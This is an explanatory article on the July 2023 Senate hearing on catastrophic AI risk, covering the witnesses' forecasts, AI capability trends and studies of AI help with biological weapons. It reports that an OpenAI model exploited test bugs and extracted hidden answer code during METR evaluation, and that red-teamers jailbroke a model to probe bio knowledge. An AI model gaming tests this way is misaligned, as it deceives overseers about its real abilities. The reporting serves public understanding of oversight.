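# The July 2023 Senate Judiciary hearing on catastrophic AI risk and principles for regulation

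## The hearing, its witnesses and the ideas they relied on

"Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation" was a United States Senate hearing on 25 July 2023 about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and laws that might limit them. It took place less than eight months after the public release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI widely discussed. Three witnesses testified under oath: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer science professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They warned that within a few years AI might help people build biological weapons, and that more advanced systems might later escape human control. Each also proposed measures for Congress to take.

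### The subcommittee and the afternoon

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, one of the smaller panels of the Senate Judiciary Committee, held the hearing. The committee's 2013 web page *Privacy, Technology and the Law* lists the subcommittee's jurisdiction as mostly commercial data and online privacy, with the privacy implications of "new or emerging technologies" last. Engineered viruses are not closely related to these subjects, but senators and witnesses also spent a good part of the afternoon on faked election videos, personal data and copyright.

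In 2023 the subcommittee had eleven members, six Democrats and five Republicans. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the printed record of the hearing, the session ran from 3:07 to 5:22 p.m. with five senators present: Blumenthal, Hawley, Amy Klobuchar, Marsha Blackburn and Jon Ossoff, who has no lines in the transcript. Blackburn later became the subcommittee's chair and Klobuchar its ranking member, and Butler (2025) addressed them by those titles in *Statement of Alan Butler*, his testimony to the subcommittee for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group.

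Legislators hold hearings to gather information, and a hearing does not itself change the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a committee can hold a hearing before anyone has introduced a bill, and it does not have to draft one afterwards or send one to the full chamber. The guide defines an "oversight" hearing as one that checks how the executive branch carries out public policy. Despite its title, the July hearing fits that definition poorly, because the senators were collecting material for bills.

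Blumenthal said he wanted to move from general principles to specific recommendations and to use the hearing to write "real laws, enforceable laws". The subcommittee had already heard Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, on 16 May. Blumenthal and Hawley had since introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal protection that Section 230 gives social media companies.

Each witness read a short statement and then took questions in seven-minute rounds. Each had also filed a longer written testimony, and the written and spoken versions sometimes differ. For example, Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, used the term "termination obligation" in writing but said "kill switch" at the hearing.

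### Three witnesses, one signature

Amodei had worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot and had released Claude 2 earlier that month. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside its duty to shareholders. Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) described it on the morning of the hearing as slower than OpenAI to release products. But Anthropic was still selling the technology whose dangers Amodei was there to describe, and Google owned part of the company.

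*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) gives three reasons for building powerful AI despite its risks. The benefits would be profound if people could manage the risks. If the United States gave the technology up, its adversaries would have it instead. And the best defences against powerful AI often need powerful AI, so a company that wants to develop them has to work at the frontier. Any leading AI company could make the last two arguments, however careless it was, and neither settles how fast such a company should go. Compulsory safety tests might also benefit a firm that already runs them. But Amodei also wrote that strict standards could slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary, which counts against that suspicion because a chief executive would not obviously volunteer it.

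Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, a large academic AI institute in Quebec. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), he traced his work on artificial neural networks to his graduate studies in the 1980s, so he was in effect warning against the success of his own field.

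Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had worked on AI for more than 40 years and co-wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI and had spent the previous decade on what he calls the problem of control, which is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He also took part in five international efforts to govern AI, including an OECD expert group, which he co-chaired, and the European Union's AI Act, whose drafters he had advised.

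Bengio told the senators that many academics are good judges of what companies do because they have reputations to protect and no commercial ties. That is fair, but professors have interests too. He and Russell both asked for much more money for AI safety research, the field they work in.

All three witnesses had signed the same public statement, which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement describes the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several AI companies also signed. The statement contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so a signature shows little more than that the signer took the danger seriously. None of the witnesses thought catastrophic risk far-fetched, and none spoke for companies such as Meta that publish their models for anyone to download.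 Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence about expert opinion than it may have seemed to the senators.

### What the companies had already promised

On 21 July, four days before the hearing, the White House had announced voluntary commitments by seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight points. The companies would

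- test their models for dangers, using outsiders as well as staff;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- guard unreleased models against theft;
- reward outsiders who report faults;
- mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- study harms such as bias and loss of privacy;
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

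Any points about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2.

Blumenthal praised the White House for acting but called the companies' commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". Russell objected to the phrase "give significant attention", which was all the companies promised to do about several of the gravest dangers when designing their tests, including help with weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. The main gap is that the companies promised to run tests but did not promise to hold back a model that failed one.

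"Unspecific" is a little harsh on some of the eight commitments. The one on theft, for example, commits companies to limit access to staff who need it and to set up a programme for detecting insider threats. "Unenforceable" is harder to dispute, since the text has no penalties and assigns no one to check compliance. The White House described the commitments as a first step and wrote that new laws would be necessary. Amodei, whose company had signed, wanted legislation to make the testing compulsory and require models to pass.

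### How a language model works

Most of the testimony concerned large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Russell explained in writing how they work. A language model estimates how likely any sequence of words is, so "happy birthday" gets a higher probability than "happy under". The simplest version counts pairs of words in a body of text, and sentences generated from those counts hardly resemble English. A model that bases each word on the previous three produces passable grammar but no coherent meaning. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described used about the previous 3,000 words and could write coherent arguments and working computer programs.

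Counting cannot get anyone that far, because almost every long sequence of words is unique. Developers use a neural network instead, a mathematical circuit with a huge number of adjustable values, 175 billion of them in Russell's example. Training starts with those values set more or less arbitrarily. The network receives a passage of text and produces a prediction of the next word; a program compares the prediction with the word that actually follows, then shifts all the values very slightly so that the right word would have come out as more likely. This repeats across several hundred billion words. (Russell described the adjustments as random. Strictly, chance enters in the choice of passages, and a calculation fixes the direction of each adjustment.)

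A model's weights are the values it has when training ends. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Bengio said that training a large model costs around a hundred million dollars, while adapting a finished one to a new purpose costs very little. Much of what the witnesses proposed follows from this difference. Few organisations can make a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but many people could misuse one once its weights were public.

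Developers do not write down how such a model should behave, and they cannot tell how it will behave by reading its weights, so they shape its behaviour with more training. They first train the model on sample conversations written by paid workers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which thousands of people rank alternative answers for qualities such as accuracy and politeness. The developers turn these rankings into a measure of answer quality and train the model further towards answers that score well. RLHF makes racist remarks and advice on weapons rarer but does not eliminate them.

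Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaces part of the human ranking. The developers write a list of principles, and a copy of the model judges and criticises answers against that list to produce the training signal. This saves human labour, but Amodei told Blumenthal that writing down a principle does not mean the model will follow it. Russell saw no guarantee that machine rankings match human ones. He compared both methods to nuclear plants, writing that "they leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

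Red teaming is a form of testing, not training. People deliberately try to make a model behave badly, for instance by coaxing it into explaining how to make a toxin, so that the developers can find dangers before the public does. Red teaming can prove that a model has a fault, but a team that finds none may have missed one.

### Risks now, soon and later

Amodei grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. The short-term risks, already present or imminent, were bias, invasion of privacy, copyright disputes, factual errors and propaganda. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, between mid-2025 and mid-2026. He expected that by then AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to use it for large-scale destruction, especially through biology, and for it to shift the balance of power between nations. Long-term risks would arise as AI systems came to act on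 their own in the world and became harder to control. The most extreme of these was existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. He noted that effects on employment did not fit neatly into any one group.

He spent most of his time on the middle group of risks, which he told the senators had an "alarming combination of imminence and severity". He thought long-term risks were real but too abstract to legislate about directly, and suggested approaching them through nearer dangers, which would serve as practice.

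The scheme sorts risks by cause as well as by date. The medium-term danger is mainly misuse, meaning harm by people who use AI for a harmful purpose. The long-term danger is mainly misalignment, a gap between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Misalignment becomes a loss of control once people can no longer correct or stop the system. The practice argument holds if misuse comes well before misalignment, but Amodei was not sure how long the gap would be. Under questioning he put truly autonomous models further off than the biological risk, but said the wait "might not be a whole lot more than that". The argument also depends on how much of the practice carries over. Teaching a chatbot to refuse questions about pathogens is little preparation for controlling a system that acts by itself. A working testing organisation, however, could add new tests as new dangers appeared,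 and Amodei did want tests for a system's ability to escape control.

Bengio organized his analysis around four factors that a government can influence: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match human intentions, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. Russell began with the problem of controlling AI, which Amodei would have approached last. The three witnesses' recommendations still overlap a good deal. The table combines written and spoken testimony, including points that a witness agreed to only when a senator asked.

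| Subject | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and compute | Secure the supply chain, from chip-making machines onwards | Register models trained with more than a set amount of compute | Hardware that runs only software shown to be safe |
| Trained models | Strict cybersecurity; caution over open release of large models | Access to the most capable models by licence only | Trace harmful output to its source model; consider liability for open release |
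| Before release | Compulsory tests, during training and again before release | Independent audits and documented safety analysis | Providers must show that a system meets safety criteria |
| After release | Recall if tests prove wrong; incident reporting | Incident reporting | Recall for unacceptable behaviour; termination obligation; incident reporting |
| Institutions | The federal standards institute NIST, or any body that can act fast | One US agency; a treaty and a United Nations agency | A new US agency; an international coordinating body |
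| Research | Public money for measuring AI risks | Safety spending to match spending on capability; secure laboratories for countermeasures | AI that is safe by design |

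## How fast the witnesses said AI was improving

Amodei extrapolated that the medium-term risks were two to three years away, and his written testimony includes the arithmetic. He called the pace of progress the most important thing to understand about AI. He also called it "predictable", because a few simple factors drove it and he did not expect them to slow down soon. Bengio and Russell agreed that AI was moving fast but were much less sure where it would be in three years.

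### Amodei's formula

Amodei wrote that multiplying three quantities gives a rough measure of an AI system's power: the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He wrote that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year and that chip speed was doubling every one to two years. Algorithmic efficiency was doubling about once a year, which means that developers needed about half as much computation each year to get the same result.

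The factors multiply, so fairly modest rates produce very large totals. Doubling every two years means growing by a factor of 1.41 (the square root of two) each year.

| Factor, growth per year | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 5 |
| Speed of chips | 1.41 | 2 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2 | 2 |
| All three together | about 5.7 | 20 |
| All three after three years | about 181 | 8,000 |

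The first two factors together make up training compute, so Amodei was in effect estimating that it grows by a factor of 2.8 to 10 a year. Other estimates fall inside that range. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports on Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, and the rate in its title is equivalent to a factor of about 5.3 a year. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell cited the investor Ian Hogarth for a 100-million-fold rise in the compute budgets of the largest projects since 2012, which over eleven years is also a factor of about 5.3 a year.

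More recent figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cover all the AI chips in the world rather than those used for any one model. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Hardware has therefore kept growing as Amodei expected, but at a rate near the bottom of his range.

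Training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only if developers use a larger share of the stock or train for longer. If the largest runs grow by a factor of 5.3 a year and the stock by a factor of 3.3, those runs' share of the stock would quadruple every three years, which cannot go on for long.

The third factor is harder to check, partly because it is not independent of the other two. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that do little for small models and much more for large ones. In his made-up example, one design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If many advances are like this, a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too, and Amodei's product would fall by more than his formula implies. (Davidson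 was asking whether AI could speed up its own development without more hardware. He thought the effect on that question was probably small.)

The formula also leaves out the compute a model uses after training to answer questions or carry out tasks. This mattered less in 2023 than it does now. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Prices also fall as models become cheaper to run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

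### From compute to ability

Because a system with 181 times the inputs is not 181 times as intelligent, Amodei needed some link between the inputs and what a model can do. He relied on a pattern of "smooth, rapid improvement" that he had helped document at OpenAI from 2018.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI paper that Amodei co-wrote, quantifies the pattern. A model's error in predicting the next word falls by about 3.4% each time compute doubles. Growth of 181 times, or seven and a half doublings, therefore cuts the error by about 23%, and growth of 8,000 times, or thirteen doublings, cuts it by about 36%. The two cases differ much less in error reduction than in compute, so Amodei's uncertainty about the rates weakens his argument less than the table suggests.

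The link between prediction error and particular skills is weaker. No formula gives the error at which a model becomes able to write a working program or plan an experiment. Amodei's example was humour. In 2021 people thought it absurd that an AI system might tell a good joke, but by 2023 chatbots often did. That shows how quickly a skill can arrive, but nobody had used the trend in prediction error to work out when it would. Bengio wrote that the leap from combining known methods with huge amounts of data and compute was "unexpected", and he told the senators that "research is impossible to predict". Both men can be right, since a model's average error may be predictable even when its next skill is not. But Amodei went on to make a forecast about biological weapons, which was a forecast about particular skills.

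### Bengio's range and Russell's missing pieces

Amodei gave no date for human-level AI, which Bengio defined as AI that is at least comparable to humans on most cognitive tasks. Bengio had once expected it in somewhere between a few decades and a century. By July 2023 his written estimate was "a few years to a couple of decades", and he wrote that Hinton and LeCun, who shared his Turing Award, had come to the same view. In his opening statement at the hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, his estimate was "a few years or decades", which has no upper limit.

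Bengio's range is so wide that it cannot be proved wrong before the 2040s. He thought that if human-level AI came within five years, by the middle of 2028, scientists, regulators and international organisations would most likely not be ready. He also did not expect progress to stop at the human level, because computers can take in many sources at once and copy what they have learned. ChatGPT had absorbed in a few months an amount of text that would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes to read.

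The three laureates disagreed about how much was still missing. Hinton thought researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients. Bengio and LeCun thought the field understood intuition but still lacked parts of reasoning. Bengio added that his own research made him think a breakthrough might be close.

Russell thought more was missing than that. He used a stricter standard, AGI, which has to match or exceed people in every relevant dimension, and he wrote that more data and computing power were unlikely to lead to it on their own. Developers also seemed to be running out of good text to train on. His example of what was out of reach was LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from over a billion light years away. People built it on hundreds of years of physics, and Russell saw "not even the beginning of an idea" of how a language model could do something similar.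 He thought AGI needed several conceptual breakthroughs, including

- a design that guarantees a consistent internal model of the world, which he doubted that a text predictor had (ChatGPT had told one of his colleagues that an elephant is bigger than a cat, and then that neither is bigger);
- a way of learning in which discoveries build on earlier discoveries;
- a way for a system to plan and manage its activity over long periods.

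Russell gave no date, because he thought it very difficult to predict when researchers would find these pieces. He said every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt AGI was much closer than they had previously estimated. Hinton had previously estimated 30 to 50 years or longer, but now estimated 5 to 20.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell told a story to warn against taking comfort from his list. On 11 September 1933, at a meeting in Leicester, someone asked Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, whether people might unlock the energy of the atom in 25 or 30 years. Rutherford replied that anyone who looked for power there was "talking moonshine". The next morning the physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity.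 Blumenthal retold the story at the hearing.

The story shows how unreliable an expert's confidence can be when the missing piece is an idea, but it is weaker evidence about timing. Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933 but did not know of any element in which it would work. Chemists in Berlin discovered the fission of uranium at the end of 1938, and the first controlled chain reaction followed in December 1942. Even in this case, there were nine years between the idea and a working reactor, which left some time to prepare.

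Russell also chose a case in which the sceptic was wrong, but the history of AI includes well-known predictions that were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Russell attached a better argument to the story, which is that preparing for AGI too early leaves people with time to spare, while preparing too late could end the human species. The argument holds even if AGI is not close, as long as the burden of preparing is small compared with the possible loss. Amodei did not expect the burden to be small, because he thought strict testing might slow AI development substantially.

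### What models could do by late 2026

The best-known measure of progress since the hearing comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them to help establish how long each task takes a person. A model then attempts every task six times. It succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, and its time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can run by itself. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.

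In its January update to the measure, METR (2026) found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the start of 2026 the record was about five hours, and the old trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts around the start of 2026. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

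METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main figures, partly from the news site The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year, compared with 3.3 times on the old trend.

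The exact horizons are uncertain. By January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Cheating also makes the estimates less reliable. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes exploited bugs in the tests and in one case extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number a robust measurement.

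The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked, but the growth from hours to a week is outside that easy range.

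Epoch's index, which combines many tests, also suggests faster progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* a record score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, higher than the earlier trend predicted.

One likely reason is that AI now does part of the research. The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But Anthropic has told investors that it "may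 imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Amodei's formula assumed a constant rate of algorithmic progress, but the rate is not constant if better models speed up the search for better algorithms.

Progress has been slower on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

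### Which of Russell's limits have fallen

Russell said that the language models of 2023 could not reliably add long numbers, despite millions of examples in their training data. He also said that they had no memory except the text in the context window, the stretch of text a model can take into account at once, and that they could not think for long before answering, because the input passes through a fixed number of network layers to produce the output.

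Addition is no longer an obstacle, because the agents that METR tests write and run programs, and a one-line program can add numbers of any length.

The limit on deliberation has also gone. Each word still passes through a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes out its working goes through them again for every word, so more working means more calculation. From about 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to do this at length, rewarding attempts that ended in a correct answer. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This dependence on checkable answers helps explain why judgement lags.

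Progress on memory has been partial. Context windows have become much longer, and an agent can keep notes in files and read them later, which is enough for a task that would take a person a week. This is still some way from Russell's cumulative learning, in which the system itself would become more capable with experience.

Most of this came from new methods, although they needed large models and a great deal of compute to work. Russell was right that scaling alone would not be enough and that the missing methods might turn up quickly. Amodei was partly right too, since algorithms are one of his three factors. But his factor of two a year describes doing the same job with less compute, and his formula can't be used to predict methods that let a model do a job it could not do before.

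Building LIGO, Russell's example, requires more than any of these three abilities. Its builders had to raise money, make instruments and work for decades without a program to check each step. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work like that, and Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example.

### The forecasts so far

Amodei wrote that in two to three years AI might produce "extraordinary insights in broad swaths of many science and engineering disciplines". That period ended in July 2026. He was right to expect large gains, which models have made in programming and mathematics. But "broad swaths" was too strong, since the clearest advances are in fields where a computer can check the work.

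Cotra's forecasts for software engineering, by contrast, were too cautious. The old trend in time horizons would also have been too cautious for 2026. It implied a horizon at the end of the year about half as long as the working week that Faisal reports.

Bengio's forecast of human-level AI can't be scored yet, because the five years he told the senators were "really worrisome" run until mid-2028. In November 2026 Cotra wrote that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) within a year. That would fall within Bengio's five years, but it depends on nothing slowing the compounding.

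## Misuse: biological weapons and the forecast of two to three years

Amodei's most specific forecast was that within two to three years, AI might help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. It is one of the easier warnings from the hearing to check, because that period has nearly passed and researchers have since run controlled trials on the question.

### Amodei's argument

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, his argument has four steps:

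1. Some steps in making a biological weapon need specialised expertise that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. This is one of the things that currently protects the public from attacks.
2. The AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably".
3. A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces.
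4. Many more people could then carry out large-scale attacks.

He named 2025 and 2026, with some chance of 2024. He was forecasting what AI would make possible, not whether anyone would attack. He also put no number on the "substantial risk", so no outcome could prove him flatly wrong.

The third step is more plausible than it may look, because reliability matters in a long process. Suppose a project has 20 steps and one wrong answer ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the project only 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete it 82% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real people notice and correct some mistakes, but the example shows how an improvement of a few points on a test could take a model from nearly useless to dangerous.

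The fourth step is harder to defend. Some of the expertise missing from textbooks is information that specialists have but rarely write down, such as the usual reasons an experiment fails, and a chatbot can pass that on. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skills that people acquire by practice. A chatbot can describe these skills, but the user still has to learn them. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and a way to avoid notice. A model could therefore supply all the information missing from textbooks without giving many more people the ability to attack.

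### What Anthropic's study disclosed

Amodei's evidence for the second step was a six-month study by his own company, Anthropic. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after the hearing, is the main public account of the study. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning one of the company's models through a secure interface, without the monitoring that covers the public version. They also learned to jailbreak the model, or get around its training to refuse.

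The experts found that the model could sometimes give accurate and detailed answers at an expert level, infrequently in most areas but more often in some. Larger models did better, and Anthropic thought that access to tools could improve them further. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, and could enable some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

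Anthropic withheld the questions, the scores and the names of the areas where the model did well. This was understandable, since such a list would help an attacker, but it meant outsiders could not check the extrapolation. Amodei told the senators that every government official his company had briefed found the results disquieting. Their reaction is some evidence that the findings were not trivial, but it cannot replace the data.

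The more important gap is in the method. Researchers define uplift as how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the other tools that person has. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the AI system with people who don't. Anthropic's post lists a comparison with a search engine among the experiments the company still wanted to run, so its conclusion about uplift rested on expert judgement.

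The post also describes the risk as two to three years away "if unmitigated", a condition missing from Amodei's spoken forecast, although he did mention at the hearing that Anthropic had put safeguards in place. The post reports that two measures had already helped. One was a change in training that made the model better at distinguishing harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. The other was a classifier, a separate program that checks text and blocks what looks dangerous.

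In his *Written Statement* to a Senate forum that December, Casagrande (2023) said that his firm, Gryphon Scientific, had also been red teaming leading models and running controlled experiments with their developers since February.

### The two studies that Russell cited

Russell supported the same concern in his written testimony with two published studies.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, outlined how people obtain them, and rarely refused. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified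 them.

The exercise had no internet-only group, and participants could use search engines alongside the chatbots, so we can't tell how much the chatbots contributed. The viruses and methods were already in the scientific literature, and people with a search engine might have found the same things, perhaps more slowly. The participants had also heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics earlier in the course. Soice and colleagues were open about most of this. They called the exercise qualitative and wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. They also thought none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. In their view, smallpox would certainly cause one if released but was out of reach for non-scientists, and the other three might not spread well enough. The exercise is good evidence that the refusal training of early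 2023 was weak, but it isn't evidence of uplift over internet search.

Another paper from the same month, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), leaves open whether chatbots were better than search engines at teaching dangerous biology. It argues that they could be, because a chatbot can raise a point the user did not know to ask about. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose biological weapons programme failed. One hypothesis is that it failed because the cult's lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood something basic about the agent he was working with.

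Russell's other study, by Urbina and colleagues in 2022, used an AI model for designing drugs and involved neither biology nor a language model. The team reversed the model's scoring so that it sought out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design, reports that the system produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents. Nobody made any of them. The list is still far from a weapon, because someone would have to find out which candidates are as toxic as predicted and then produce them. But the study does show how small a change can turn a useful scientific model towards harm.

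### The first controlled comparisons

Two organisations published comparisons of AI with the internet in early 2024. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* set out the principle that the risk from AI should be measured by how much AI improves on existing resources.

The research organisation RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. RAND found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. OpenAI tested how well 100 people, working individually, could find the information needed for such an attack. It found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy mildly at most, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

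Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports an objection to OpenAI's statistics. The company applied a correction that raised the threshold for calling a result significant. Researchers often do this when they make many comparisons, because a few will look significant by chance. But the correction also makes a real effect easier to miss, which may be the worse mistake in a study meant to give early warning. Walsh also notes that participants only looked for information and did not try to make anything, so even a clear gain might have overstated the danger.

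Neither result contradicted Amodei, who had said the effects were still small, but they showed that the popular interpretation of the MIT exercise was overstated.

### Stronger safeguards from 2025

By early 2025, a small controlled study by Anthropic had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some uplift over people without a model, although even the best plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that notable uplift in Anthropic's trials of this model and Claude Opus 4 contributed to a stricter safety designation for Opus 4, AI Safety Level 3. It also notes that earlier uplift studies had very small samples, such as 8 to 10 people.

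Anthropic released Opus 4 under these stricter rules in May 2025, 22 months after the hearing. OpenAI took a similar step that July with its ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology. Both companies called the decision a precaution and did not claim to have proved their models dangerous. The timing fits Amodei's forecast well but confirms it only weakly, since one of the two companies was his own.

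Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the safeguards of 2025 were mostly meant to stop novices from getting help to recreate known weapons. The company's tests had shown that models such as Opus 4 were far from being able to help a skilled scientist do dangerous research. Anthropic no longer has that assurance about its newest models, so it released Claude Fable 5 with filters that restrict a much wider range of biological questions, including many with peaceful uses.

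How well such safeguards work is uncertain. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, which used models from mid-2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that assessed recent OpenAI models before release, did not test systematically whether a determined user could get round their protections, and it remained concerned that these models might help experts. Filters on one company's models also don't prevent misuse of a model that someone has downloaded and altered.

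### What the models know

The part of the forecast about knowledge has held up best. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. That result dates from 2025, the first of the years Amodei had named.

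Zhang and colleagues tested whether people with no expertise can use this knowledge. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI models and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each under one of the two conditions. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

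This is a large effect, but the comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Ten people did most of the written work, so the result also depends heavily on who they were. More surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. The novices were not getting the best results the models could produce, which suggests that uplift could grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

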